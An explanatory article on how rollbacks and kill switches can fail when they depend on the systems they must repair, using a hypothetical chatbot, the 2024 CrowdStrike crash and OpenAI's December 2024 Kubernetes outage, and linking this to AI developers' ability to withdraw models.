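# Rollback and emergency-disable paths that depend on the infrastructure they must repair

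## How software and AI models are changed, switched off and restored

A rollback returns a software system to an earlier version of its code, its configuration or, in an AI service, its model. A kill switch is a prepared control that turns off a feature, a model or a workload without anyone releasing new code. Companies that run online services rely on both because they change their systems constantly, and some changes do damage. *Canarying Releases*, a guide by Google's reliability engineers, attributes most of Google's incidents to newly released programs or configuration.

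To roll back a change or use a kill switch, somebody has to log in, reach a tool over a network and send an instruction to machines that can still act on it. If the bad change has broken the login system, the network or the machines, the rollback or kill switch may fail too. Engineers call it a circular dependency when a system must be working before anyone can repair it. For example, the code-hosting company GitHub keeps its own source code on github.com, so an outage of the site would cut its engineers off from the code they need to end the outage. The company therefore keeps a mirror of the code for writing fixes and finished copies of its releases for rolling back.

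### From an edit to a running fleet

Suppose an engineer edits a program. A colleague reviews and approves the edit, and it joins the shared copy of the code. The deployment system, which is the set of tools that build, approve and deliver changes to running machines, then turns the source code into a package, runs automatic tests on it and stores it. Google wants builds to be reproducible, so that the same inputs still produce the same package a week later. It also wants each package to contain few changes, because a small release is easier to undo. A later rollback uses these stored packages. A package that engineers know has worked is called a known-good version.

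New versions usually reach the fleet, meaning all the machines that run the service, in stages. Tests miss some defects because no test environment quite matches the real one, so the deployment system first gives the new version a small share of real traffic, called the canary. In Google's example, a defect makes 20% of requests fail. Releasing it to every machine at once fails 20% of all requests, while releasing it to 5% of traffic fails 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. Google assumes that finding the fault and rolling back takes about as long either way, so the canary reduces the number of people affected. Monitoring has to compare the canary directly with the remaining machines, because a 1% failure rate is hard to notice in the total. If the difference grows too large, the deployment system pauses and rolls back, or alerts a human.

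Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company, whose network carries traffic for other firms' websites, releases software in stages. New software goes first to employees' traffic and then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a check fails at any stage, a rollback starts automatically. At the time of publication, configuration changes did not go through this process, and a new setting reached 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

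Operators can deploy a new AI model the same way. Its package is mostly a very large file of the numbers produced by training, and its tests include checks on the model's answers.

### Undoing the change

A rollback largely repeats the delivery process with an older package. The deployment system fetches the known-good version from storage and instructs the machines to stop the new version and start the old one. A rollback therefore needs nearly everything the original release needed, at a time when some of it may not be working.

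A feature flag, a setting that software reads while running to turn a function on or off, avoids the second delivery. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a game whose developers are replacing one of its algorithms. They ship the old and new algorithms in the same program, which checks a flag to choose between them. Changing the flag restores the old algorithm on machines that already have it. The developers also use the flag to run a canary release, turning the new algorithm on for a random 1% of users first.

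Some flags stay in place for years as kill switches. Hodgson's example is a panel of recommendations on a home page, which takes a lot of computing to generate and which operators might turn off under heavy load. Operators need to flip such a switch very quickly, so it is of little use if flipping it requires a new release. It can also disable only what somebody put behind it beforehand. A kill switch usually depends on less infrastructure than a rollback does, but it still needs a working system to distribute the new setting to the machines.

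### The parts a repair passes through

The control plane is the part of a system that manages machines and settings. The data plane is the part that does the work for users, such as answering requests. If the control plane fails, the data plane can keep answering requests, but nobody can add machines or change settings.

*Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets of data according to rules and the control plane creates and distributes those rules. AWS considers the control plane more likely to fail because it is more complex. To start a rented machine, the control plane must find a physical host with room, attach a network connection, prepare storage, issue credentials and add security rules. This complicates repair planning because most repairs are changes, and changes tend to go through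 the control plane.

DNS, the Domain Name System, turns names into network addresses, much as a phone's contact list turns a person's name into a number. Machines cache recently used addresses, meaning they store them for a while, so a DNS failure may take some minutes to show. Login credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates that prove who someone is, and they are useful only while the system that checks them works. Configuration is the set of values that control how a program behaves without changing its code.

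### What a repair needs, and the overlap test

A recovery path is everything a repair needs: people who know what to do, access for them, tools, a network, stored versions and a machine able to receive the fix. It also includes indirect needs, which are easy to miss. GitHub describes three kinds of dependency using a hypothetical outage in which github.com cannot serve release files and engineers must run a repair script on its database machines. In a direct dependency, the script tries to download a tool from GitHub and fails. In a hidden dependency, the script uses a tool already on the machine's disk, but the tool checks GitHub for updates whenever it starts and hangs when it gets no reply. In a "transient" dependency, the script calls another internal service, which tries to download something from GitHub. Anyone who reads the script will notice a download command, but probably not a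 tool's update check. GitHub says many dependencies are discovered only during an incident.

With the list in hand, engineers can apply a simple check, the overlap test. If a fault disables a set of components and the recovery path needs any of them, that path is unusable for that fault. Write D(f) for the components that fault f disables, and N(p) for the components that path p needs, directly or indirectly. Then path p is open only if

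N(p) ∩ D(f) = ∅

which means that the two sets have no member in common. The result depends on the fault as much as on the path, so it makes little sense to call a rollback reliable without saying for which faults.

AWS's *Rely on the data plane and not the control plane during recovery* advises customers to go through the recovery plan for each workload, mark every action that needs the control plane, and look for a data-plane action that would do the same job. For example, a customer can keep spare machines running instead of ordering them during an outage. AWS also warns against plans that redirect traffic by changing DNS records. In its own DNS product, the servers that answer queries are spread around the world, and AWS designed them to meet a guarantee of 100% availability. But the systems that edit the records run in a single region, in Northern Virginia, and the guarantee does not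 cover them.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot made of eight components. Its staff can withdraw a model by rolling back to the previous one or by flipping a kill switch, which makes the gateway show users a maintenance notice instead of the chatbot.

| Component | What it does | Rollback needs it | Kill switch needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives users' messages and reads the flag | No | Yes |
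| Model servers | Run the model | Yes | No |
| DNS | Turns the components' names into addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Staff login | Checks employees' credentials | Yes | Yes |
| Flag service | Stores and distributes flag settings | No | Yes |
| Deployment system | Delivers new and old versions | Yes | No |
| Control plane | Starts and stops programs on the machines | Yes | No |
| Version store | Keeps earlier models | Yes | No |

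If the company releases a new model that gives users dangerous advice about doses of medicine, how easily it can withdraw the model depends on what else has gone wrong.

Perhaps the answers are bad but all eight components work. In that case, D(f) is empty, and both the rollback and the kill switch are available.

Or perhaps the release also put a status-reporting program on every model server, and the reports have overloaded the control plane. The rollback needs the control plane, so it fails, although the same tools and stored model would have worked with the earlier fault. The kill switch runs through the flag service and the gateway, and according to the table it still works. Staff can therefore take the chatbot offline, but they cannot yet restore the old model.

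Suppose instead that a separate change to the staff login, made the same morning, has caused it to reject every password. The rollback and the kill switch both start with an employee logging in, so neither works and the dangerous advice continues. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail from one shared cause. Having a second way to withdraw the model gives the company no extra protection against this fault. Any other row in the table with two yeses is a place to check for the same weakness, and here the only one is DNS.

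The table may still overstate the kill switch's reliability. If the DNS servers get their records from the control plane, the kill switch also depends on the control plane, though nobody documented this. With the control plane overloaded, the switch would work only until the machines' cached addresses expired. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes a real outage with this dependency, in December 2024. A new monitoring program overloaded the control plane that DNS relied on, and engineers needed that same control plane to remove the program.

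The overlap test is rough because it treats each component as either working or failed, whereas an overloaded control plane may let an occasional command through. Passing the test shows only that a particular fault does not block a particular path. The path may still fail if the stored copy of the old model is corrupt, or if the only person who knows where the switch is cannot be reached.

### Stopping harm, restoring service, regaining access

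People often speak of "recovery" as one job, but the chatbot company has three on its hands, and they need different things.

The harm stops once users no longer receive the dangerous advice. This does not require an older model, or even a working chatbot. In the example, the kill switch needs four components to stop the harm, and the rollback needs six. This favours the kill switch because, according to AWS's *Static stability*, the most reliable recovery mechanisms are those that require the fewest changes.

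Restoring the old version gives users a chatbot again, running a known-good model. A successful rollback stops the harm and restores service in one step, which is perhaps why the two are easy to confuse. If the rollback fails, a company that has planned only for rollback also has no way to stop the harm.

Regaining access means that staff can control their own systems again. This doesn't help users directly, but when the login is broken, everything else depends on it. Companies prepare with break-glass access, which is emergency access that bypasses the normal approval or login steps and leaves a log for later review. At Cloudflare, it lets certain employees raise their own privileges to take urgent action in a severe incident. A company may also keep an out-of-band path, a recovery path that does not use the normal network, login system or deployment system. For the chatbot, this could be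 as crude as a technician in the data centre with permission to unplug the gateway. Unplugging it would stop the dangerous advice within seconds of the technician's arrival, but it would not restore any service or let staff log in.

### Why AI developers' safety plans depend on this

AI developers cannot find every dangerous ability or use of a model before release, so their safety plans depend partly on being able to act afterwards. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can block particular users, limit how many outputs the model produces per hour, filter outputs or remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down altogether. The framework treats carrying out such a measure as one stage, and repairing the model and returning it to service as another. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to arrange fallbacks for customers in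 advance, because a sudden shutdown can do harm where, say, an emergency service relies on the model. These measures assume that the developer controls access to the model, and O'Brien and colleagues consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

Developers have since written withdrawal into their own policies. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June allows the company to "temporarily fully shut down" a system if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably raise a risk, until staff have a more targeted response. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the inability to reliably shut down a model in its description of loss of control. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also covered replacement. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place,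 even interim ones, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one. That version is now useful mainly as an illustration, since version 3.4 has been in force since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Replacing the model would require a stored model, machines to run it on and a way of getting it there.

These policies set out who may decide to withdraw a model and on what grounds. Carrying out that decision depends on logins, DNS, control planes and stored versions, as it did for the invented chatbot. A developer that relies on being able to withdraw a model therefore relies on every component used to withdraw it, including any that its engineers installed for other reasons and may never have considered safety equipment.

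## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and fixes that crashed computers could not receive

A rollback has to reach the machine that took the bad change. The chatbot company could restore its old model only if its model servers could still accept instructions. If a change crashes the machines that receive it, they can't receive the repair either, even if the login system, the network and the stored known-good version are all in order.

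In July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers, which then could not receive the fix. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

CrowdStrike, a security company, installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to watch for signs of attack. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor, including the AI models inside it, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers can keep chosen machines one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sends some detection rules separately from its cloud, in small "channel files", so that it can respond quickly to new threats. It classes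 these files as configuration data rather than code. At the time of the crashes, it did not release them in stages, and customers' version settings did not cover them.

### The mismatch and the crash

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template to the sensor for rules to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This mismatch did no harm for months because the test rules and the first four rules in real use had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look up the missing one.

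At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a channel file with two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The company's checking tool passed the file because it used the definition, which also specified 21 values. On each computer, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and accessed memory beyond the end of the list. In an ordinary program, that mistake would usually crash only the program. But part of the sensor runs as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an unhandled error crashes the whole computer.

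Restarting did not clear the fault. The sensor keeps its channel files on the computer's disk, and its driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early. A restarted computer therefore loaded the same file and was liable to crash again.

### The race to download the correction

CrowdStrike reverted the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that came online after that never received the faulty version. Those already crashing had to stay up long enough after a restart to download the corrected one. The sensor uses the newer file even when the older one is still in the folder, so nothing had to be deleted first. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable because it gets a computer online considerably faster than Wi-Fi. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* mentions customers who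 succeeded after several restarts.

Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, counted 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. Most of the workstations recovered with a reboot once the corrected file was available, but 729 devices needed hands-on repair, or about 8% of the number of crashes. This seems to conflict with Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), who write in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that the repair required direct manual access to every affected computer. ECU Health's count is probably the better guide because it comes from the people who did the repairs, although other organisations may have had slower networks and worse luck.

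On 23 July, CrowdStrike tried another remote fix by adding the bad file to its cloud list of known threats. Machines stuck in the crash loop could then recover automatically if they had a strong network connection, so this fix, too, depended on the crashing machines getting online.

Under the overlap test, the rollback depended on what the fault had disabled, which was the normal running of Windows on the customer's computer. CrowdStrike's own systems worked throughout.

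### Repairing machines by hand

When restarts failed, somebody had to remove the file without setting off the crash. The instructions from Microsoft and in CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) come to this:

1. Force the computer off, turn it on again and open the recovery menu.
2. Choose safe mode, which starts Windows with a minimal set of drivers, or stay in the recovery environment, a small separate copy of Windows kept for repairs.
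3. Type in the disk's recovery key if the computer asks for it.
4. Open the CrowdStrike folder among the system's drivers and delete any file whose name begins with "C-00000291".
5. Restart normally.

The computer could then stay running and download the corrected file in the usual way. The steps were not difficult, but they required a person at each machine. ECU Health sent its clinical informatics staff to the wards to help, who marked the affected computers with sticky notes so that nobody reported the same one twice.

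Customers cannot physically reach a rented machine in a cloud data centre, and according to The CyberWire's *Understanding the CrowdStrike induced Microsoft outage*, the big cloud platforms did not support safe mode either. Administrators instead detached the machine's disk, attached it to a healthy server, deleted the file and put the disk back. CrowdStrike also suggested restoring a snapshot, a stored copy of the disk, from before 04:09 UTC. This is a true rollback, but it loses whatever the machine had saved since the snapshot. Both methods work because a different machine does the repair, but they also need the cloud provider's control plane, which this fault did not affect.

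Some of ECU Health's servers needed only a reboot once CrowdStrike had released the correction. At every restart, these servers discard any changes made since the previous one and load a clean, preconfigured image of the whole system.

For ordinary PCs, Microsoft released a tool that started the computer from a USB drive and automated the deletion, but someone still had to take the drive to each computer. The tool could run the repair from a small copy of Windows on the drive or through safe mode, according to *Updated CrowdStrike recovery tool can save you from Blue Screen of Death*. Computers that could not use a USB drive might have to boot from the network or have their disks rewritten from scratch.

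### BitLocker keys as a second dependency

The third step in the list could stop a repair altogether. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, makes a stolen computer's files unreadable. A security chip usually unlocks the disk during a normal start, without the user noticing. Reaching the files from the recovery environment requires a long recovery key. This is sensible, because a thief would try to reach them in much the same way as a repair technician.

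Large organisations keep these keys in central management systems, and CrowdStrike's alert linked to separate instructions for six of these systems. One was Active Directory, Microsoft's system for checking staff logins and managing computers, which runs on Windows servers. If those servers also had the sensor, one file could crash both the laptops and the servers holding the laptops' keys.

This seems to have happened at least once. An administrator wrote in an anonymous online post that safe mode was impossible because the keys were in a service that nobody could log in to while Active Directory was down. One such post is little evidence of how common the problem was. An organisation in that position has to repair its directory servers first, and if those are encrypted too, it needs their keys on paper or on a drive in a safe.

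According to Microsoft's instructions, an employee could also get a key by signing in to a Microsoft website on a phone. This didn't require the crashed computer, but the employee still needed a working login, and the organisation must already have stored its keys on the site.

The day after the outage began, CrowdStrike published an experimental procedure, *BitLocker recovery without recovery keys* (2024). The technician skips the requests for a key and types a command that makes the computer start in safe mode next time. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that Pascal Gujer, a security researcher, tried it on a virtual machine without trouble. It probably works because the start-up settings are outside the encrypted part of the disk, so the chip still unlocks the rest. The technician must then log in with a local administrator's password,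 which many employees don't have. Whether the procedure helps therefore depends on where the organisation keeps its administrator passwords.

Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, said that Microsoft's own tools generally gave customers little help in recovering encrypted machines. It also warned that Windows 11 24H2, then about to be released, would encrypt new installations by default. More computers would then need a key during a repair, including some whose owners had never thought about one.

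### How quickly the machines came back

According to CrowdStrike, the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level the week before the update by 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 July, and to about 99% by the same hour on 29 July. Customers took almost eleven days to get back to roughly normal, although the company had withdrawn the file after 78 minutes.

These percentages somewhat overstate the recovery because they count all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed. If one computer in five had crashed, for example, then with 97% of sensors online, the missing 3% could be as much as 15% of the crashed machines. The last of these percentages is also hard to interpret because the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

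Tully and colleagues used independent data from repeated scans of American hospitals' internet-facing systems and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the outages they timed by scanning network addresses, 58.1% ended within six hours and 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours. Such scans mostly detect servers, which IT staff may well have repaired first, and would miss a crashed computer beside a hospital bed.

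### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the error in several places. Its build tools now check that a template's definition and the code agree on the number of inputs, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. New tests use specific values in every field. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike now releases channel files in stages, starting with a canary group and moving to larger groups of machines after monitoring. Customers can choose where and when to accept the files. Those who wait get protection against new attacks later, and CrowdStrike had used a fast route to avoid that delay. Cloudflare had also exempted configuration from its staged releases.

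These changes make a repeat less likely and would reduce the number of computers affected if one happened, but they do little for a computer that has already crashed. If a bad file reached only the first 1% of 8.5 million machines, 85,000 might still need the same repair.

Moving security software out of the kernel would be a deeper change, because an error would then crash the sensor but leave Windows running. CrowdStrike says it adopts Windows features that allow this as they become available, but in August 2024 it thought significant work remained before a security product could do without a kernel driver.

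### Quick Machine Recovery and what it still needs

Microsoft's Windows Resiliency Initiative addresses recovery on the crashed computer itself. Its main tool for mass outages is Quick Machine Recovery. According to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*, a computer that repeatedly fails to start switches to the recovery environment, connects to a network, searches Windows Update for a fix, installs it and restarts. The recovery environment receives the fix, so the computer can get it without starting the broken copy of Windows.

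The feature is available on Windows 11 from version 24H2. It is on by default for home computers and unmanaged professional ones, and off by default for managed ones. According to Microsoft's *Configure quick machine recovery by using Group Policy* (2026), the October 2026 security update extends it to Windows Server 2025, where it is also off by default. Microsoft's *Get your Arc-enabled Windows servers back online faster with Windows Recovery Environment* describes a policy, added in preview in November 2026, that turns the feature on across a fleet of servers. The organisations that CrowdStrike's update hit hardest therefore have to turn the feature on themselves before they need it.

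Had the feature existed in July 2024, and had Microsoft published a fix that deleted the bad file, many computers could probably have repaired themselves. The file left the recovery environment intact, since technicians used it for the manual repair. The feature would not work after an update that damaged both Windows and the recovery environment. It also needs a network and supports only wired connections and Wi-Fi with a shared password, so it can't use the Wi-Fi in offices where each employee or device logs in separately. A fault in the office network would also block it.

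Quick Machine Recovery does not roll anything back and depends on Microsoft to publish a fix, as Miller (2025) points out in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*. Somebody must diagnose the fault and write the repair, and Windows Update must be reachable. Microsoft calls the feature "best-effort". Organisations can require their own approval for each fix, using controls announced in Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* (2026). This protects them against a bad fix, but it adds a person and a management system to the recovery path.

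It's less clear whether the tool can repair an encrypted PC without someone entering its BitLocker key. Microsoft's list of the tool's steps does not include entering a key, but Miller expects that technicians will still have to attend to individual PCs because of the keys. Microsoft's *Recovery options in Windows* says that "most" options in the recovery environment need a key. An organisation could find out for its own machines by trying the tool on an encrypted PC.

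A newer feature, point-in-time restore, does roll back. It restores a PC's programs, settings and files from a recent copy on its own disk, without needing a published fix. Directions on Microsoft (2026) lists it as generally available since June 2026. But *Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools* (Vargas, 2025) describes a preview in which a user had to start the restore at the computer and enter the BitLocker key, and Windows kept the copies for at most 72 hours. A laptop that crashed on a Friday and reached a technician the following Tuesday might have no copy left to restore from.

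### Agents and models on customers' devices

A company that installs an AI model or a software agent on customers' devices is in much the same position as CrowdStrike. When it withdraws a version, it changes what its servers offer, but each device still has to download the change. The share of devices confirmed to be running the older version is therefore a better measure of recovery than the time of the revert, provided that the company counts devices that have not reported as unrepaired.

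The company can prepare for crashes by running the updater as a separate program that starts before the model, so that a model crash is less likely to stop the updater. The device can also keep the previous model on its disk and return to it after, say, three failed starts, without a network, a technician or an instruction from the company. The same protection should cover the model's settings and rule files, because the July 2024 fault arrived in a file that CrowdStrike did not regard as code.

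A local fallback reacts only to faults that the device can detect. A model that gives dangerous advice about medicines does not crash, so the device will not revert to the old one. Computers that were off during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike distributed the bad file in 2024 escaped it, but a laptop that goes offline with the harmful model already installed will keep using it. The company could make each copy of the model stop working after a week without contact, but a week-long failure of its own servers would then disable the healthy copies too.

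## The OpenAI outage of December 2024 and rollbacks that need an overloaded control plane

In OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024, the control plane that had to deliver the repair was overloaded. The machines themselves could have accepted a repair, unlike the customers' machines in the CrowdStrike outage. Engineers identified the cause while the first users were losing service, but needed more than four hours to restore everything.

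### How Kubernetes carries out a change

OpenAI runs its services on Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing programs on large numbers of machines. It has hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines, called nodes, that operators manage as a unit. Each cluster's control plane assigns programs to nodes and records the assignments in a database. The nodes make up the data plane, which runs the programs, including the models that answer users.

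Every change to a cluster passes through the API server, the part of the control plane that accepts requests and reads or updates the database. Engineers use it to start, update and remove programs. The nodes and many of the programs on them also send it requests, for example to find out what else is running. A large cluster has several API servers to share these requests, but an engineer's request to remove a program still competes with requests from thousands of machines.

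*Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) explains that running programs normally survive the loss of the API servers, but Kubernetes can no longer automatically add capacity or recover from machine failures. Mauskop works at Render, a cloud hosting company that has had similar incidents.

### The outage of 11 December

OpenAI deployed a new monitoring service to every cluster to collect more detailed data about its control planes. The service's configuration made each node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request took more resources in larger clusters. These requests overwhelmed the API servers in most of the large clusters. The timeline below comes from OpenAI and uses Pacific time.

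| Time | Event | Minutes after the cause was known |
|---|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | Change enters the deployment system | −53 |
| 2:51 p.m. | Rollout to the clusters begins | −25 |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts reach engineers | −3 |
| 3:16 p.m. | Engineers identify the cause; first effects on users | 0 |
| 3:20 p.m. | Rollout reaches the last clusters | 4 |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic to healthy clusters | 11 |
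| 3:40 p.m. | Worst point for users | 24 |
| 4:36 p.m. | First cluster recovers | 80 |
| 5:45 p.m. | ChatGPT has largely recovered | 149 |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered | 262 |

Engineers already knew the cause when the 262 minutes of user impact began, so a quicker diagnosis would have helped very little, except perhaps by stopping the rollout before it reached the last clusters.

OpenAI had tools for detecting and rolling back bad deployments, and the detection worked. But removing the monitoring service required a change to the cluster, and that request had to go through the API servers that the service was overloading.

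Overload can explain why not even one small request could get through. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Avoiding overload in distributed systems by putting the smaller service in control* explains that beyond a breaking point, the useful work a system does drops quickly to zero. Machines whose requests fail then make the overload worse by retrying. Amazon takes particular care where callers outnumber the servers they call by 100 to 1 or more. OpenAI's largest research clusters had five API servers each, according to its *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), so a 7,500-node cluster had a ratio of 1,500 nodes to 1 server.

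Kubernetes can prioritize some requests over others. The engineering blog ahmet.im, whose author also works with large clusters, describes ranking administrators' requests above those of monitoring programs, so that an administrator has a better chance of deleting one that is causing problems. The author thinks this helps "a little bit" but does not know whether OpenAI had set it up.

### Why the tests and rollout checks missed it

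The day before the outage, OpenAI tried the monitoring service in a staging cluster, a test copy of the real environment, and saw no problem. The cluster was probably too small to reveal it. If each of a cluster's n nodes sends requests that require work proportional to n, the total load is proportional to n². If the staging cluster had 100 nodes and a production cluster had 5,000, the production cluster would be 50 times as large, but the load on its control plane would be 2,500 times as great.

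Mauskop suggests how a simple request can create so much work. Monitoring services usually run one copy on every node, and each copy may request a list of the programs on its own node. The Kubernetes database does not index programs by node, so unless the API server can use its cache, it has to read the list for the entire cluster and then discard nearly all of it. According to Techzine's *How Microsoft scales Azure Kubernetes Service for OpenAI*, OpenAI's clusters have grown to 50,000 and even 75,000 nodes. Microsoft has also made the API servers more efficient, but the work created by these requests grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the servers would have to be far more efficient to offset it.

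Before deploying the service, OpenAI checked its processor and memory use in all clusters, but not the load on the API servers. During the rollout, it monitored the health of its services more closely than the health of the clusters running them.

DNS caching then delayed the visible damage. After a control plane failed, the programs on its nodes could still find one another through cached addresses, which expired over about 20 minutes. A cluster that received the change at 2:51 could therefore look healthy until around 3:11, two-thirds of the way through the 29-minute rollout. Once the caches were empty, the nodes sent many more queries to the DNS servers, which added to the load on the control plane.

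A slower rollout would probably have caught the fault. At ahmet.im's company, engineers release changes to production clusters one region at a time and wait 30 to 60 minutes after each batch, which is longer than OpenAI's cached addresses lasted. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) objects that even a canary with real traffic can't reveal problems that occur only under full load. That is a good objection to testing on a few machines, but here the overload arose separately inside each cluster, so a canary of one whole large cluster should have shown it, provided that engineers were watching the API servers or waited for the caches to expire.

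### Three ways back in

OpenAI's engineers tried three fixes at once. They could apparently start each one from outside the overloaded API servers, by changing machines or network rules.

They made the clusters smaller. Removing nodes reduces both the number of requests and the work each one requires, so by the n² estimate, halving a cluster would cut the load to a quarter. It also leaves fewer machines to serve users, though many of the machines were of little use while their programs couldn't find one another.

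The engineers also blocked network access to the Kubernetes administrative interface. This stops new expensive requests from reaching the API servers, so the servers can work through their backlog and recover. The monitoring service is still installed, but it can't overload the servers while the block is in place, and engineers can remove it during that time. A block that is too broad would also shut out the engineers and any other program that needs the control plane.

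The third approach was to add API servers, so that there was enough capacity for both the flood of requests and the rollback request. This does not always work. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes adding API servers to a cluster that had become slow after passing 500 nodes. This seemed to help for a while, but the bottleneck was the database's disk, which the extra servers did not relieve.

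OpenAI says that the three efforts together restored enough control to remove the service, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Surfing Complexity points out that any of them could have made matters worse, and that engineers have to gamble during an incident. The last cluster recovered 182 minutes after the first, partly because many services in the recovering clusters tried to download what they needed at the same time, an example of a restart surge.

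### Earlier overloads at OpenAI

OpenAI had known about this hazard for years. In 2018, it found that two monitoring tools were, by default, querying the API servers from every node of a cluster with more than 1,000 nodes. Making them query less often stabilized the load. By 2021, it had a general rule to try to keep programs that run on every node from contacting the API server, and it recommended putting a caching service in between where contact was necessary. The 2024 monitoring service broke this rule. The 2018 and 2021 accounts both concern research clusters, so perhaps the rule never became a check that every team's deployments had to pass.

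OpenAI also had a much more recent warning, an outage on 25 November 2024, 16 days before the larger one. OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024) describes how a change to the labels on namespaces, which are named divisions of a cluster, caused the networking software to recompute a lot of data. The small clusters could handle the extra work, but it overwhelmed the control planes of three of the largest GPU clusters. At the peak, 23% of requests from ChatGPT's Enterprise customers failed. Engineers moved work out of the affected clusters by hand, which was harder because the control planes were not responding. They then worked with OpenAI's cloud provider to add control-plane machines and reduce the number of data-plane machines.

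The December outage was therefore the same kind of failure as November's, triggered by a different change. After November, OpenAI had locked namespace changes and frozen certain types of infrastructure deployment. The lock addressed November's exact trigger, but the freeze evidently did not stop the deployment of the monitoring service. OpenAI was still improving how it managed fleet-wide changes. The November repair was useful practice, since engineers reused two of its methods in December.

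### The five promised measures

After the December outage, OpenAI promised to:

1. release all infrastructure configuration changes in stages, monitoring the clusters as well as the services on them;
2. test faults deliberately, by running the data plane without its control plane and by releasing bad changes to see whether its systems roll them back;
3. build break-glass access to the API servers that works in any circumstances;
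4. separate the two planes, so that important services no longer need the control plane;
5. speed up recovery, with better caching, limits on the rate of downloads when clusters start, and regular exercises in replacing a whole cluster.

Of these measures, only break-glass access directly addresses the lockout. Staged releases make an overload less likely, and separating the control and data planes makes it less harmful, but engineers facing an overloaded API server would still need a way to access it.

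OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it has finished any of the five, but its accounts of later outages give some indication of progress. On 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many GPU servers off from the network, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI said that recovery took longer because it lacked break-glass tools for restoring the servers' network connections. The promised access to API servers requires different tools, so the outage does not show that OpenAI had failed to build them. However, OpenAI was still "planning regular disaster recovery drills" six months after promising regular exercises, which suggests that it had not yet fulfilled that promise. The update had arrived through an automatic daily process, which OpenAI then replaced with controlled, scheduled updates.

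The record on staged releases is mixed. OpenAI (2026) describes an outage on 2 June 2026 in which a configuration rollout made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared system and use up that system's capacity. Engineers could disable the configuration this time, but OpenAI was still strengthening its canary releases and rollout controls for infrastructure settings 18 months after the promise. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Delivery / CD*, describes a team that develops staged rollouts and automatic rollback across dozens of clusters. The advertisement confirms that OpenAI is investing in this work, but not how many changes go through the staged rollouts.

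There is less evidence about fault testing. According to *OpenAI*, a summary by the incident-management software vendor ilert, automatic failover moved too little traffic during an outage in July 2026, and engineers had to redirect traffic by hand. OpenAI then planned to expand its failure testing.

None of these later accounts describes engineers being locked out of an overloaded Kubernetes control plane. The promised access may have prevented it, or the kind of fault that causes it may not have happened again.

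### Static stability

The fourth promise follows a design rule that Amazon calls static stability. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, defines a statically stable system as one that keeps working when a dependency becomes impaired. The system may miss new information during that time, but whatever worked before continues to work.

Amazon's example is EC2, its service for renting machines. Each physical server keeps a local copy of the information it needs to route its customers' network traffic. If the control plane fails, the server won't receive updates about new machines or security rules, but existing traffic still flows. According to AWS, a rented machine can even restart without the control plane.

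The rule also applies to capacity. A service spread over three separate groups of data centres can run each group at about 66% of the load engineers have tested it for. If one group fails, the other two can take over its share without new machines. This takes 50% more capacity than the service normally needs, which would be a large expense for a company that runs on GPU servers.

DNS kept OpenAI's data plane from being statically stable, although exactly how is uncertain. OpenAI says its services need the API server to look up addresses. Mauskop thinks this isn't quite right, because standard Kubernetes DNS servers need the API server when they start but can answer from memory afterwards. He learned this from an outage in January 2022, when Render rebooted control-plane machines that were also running its DNS servers. The DNS servers could not start again, and services that had been working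 failed.

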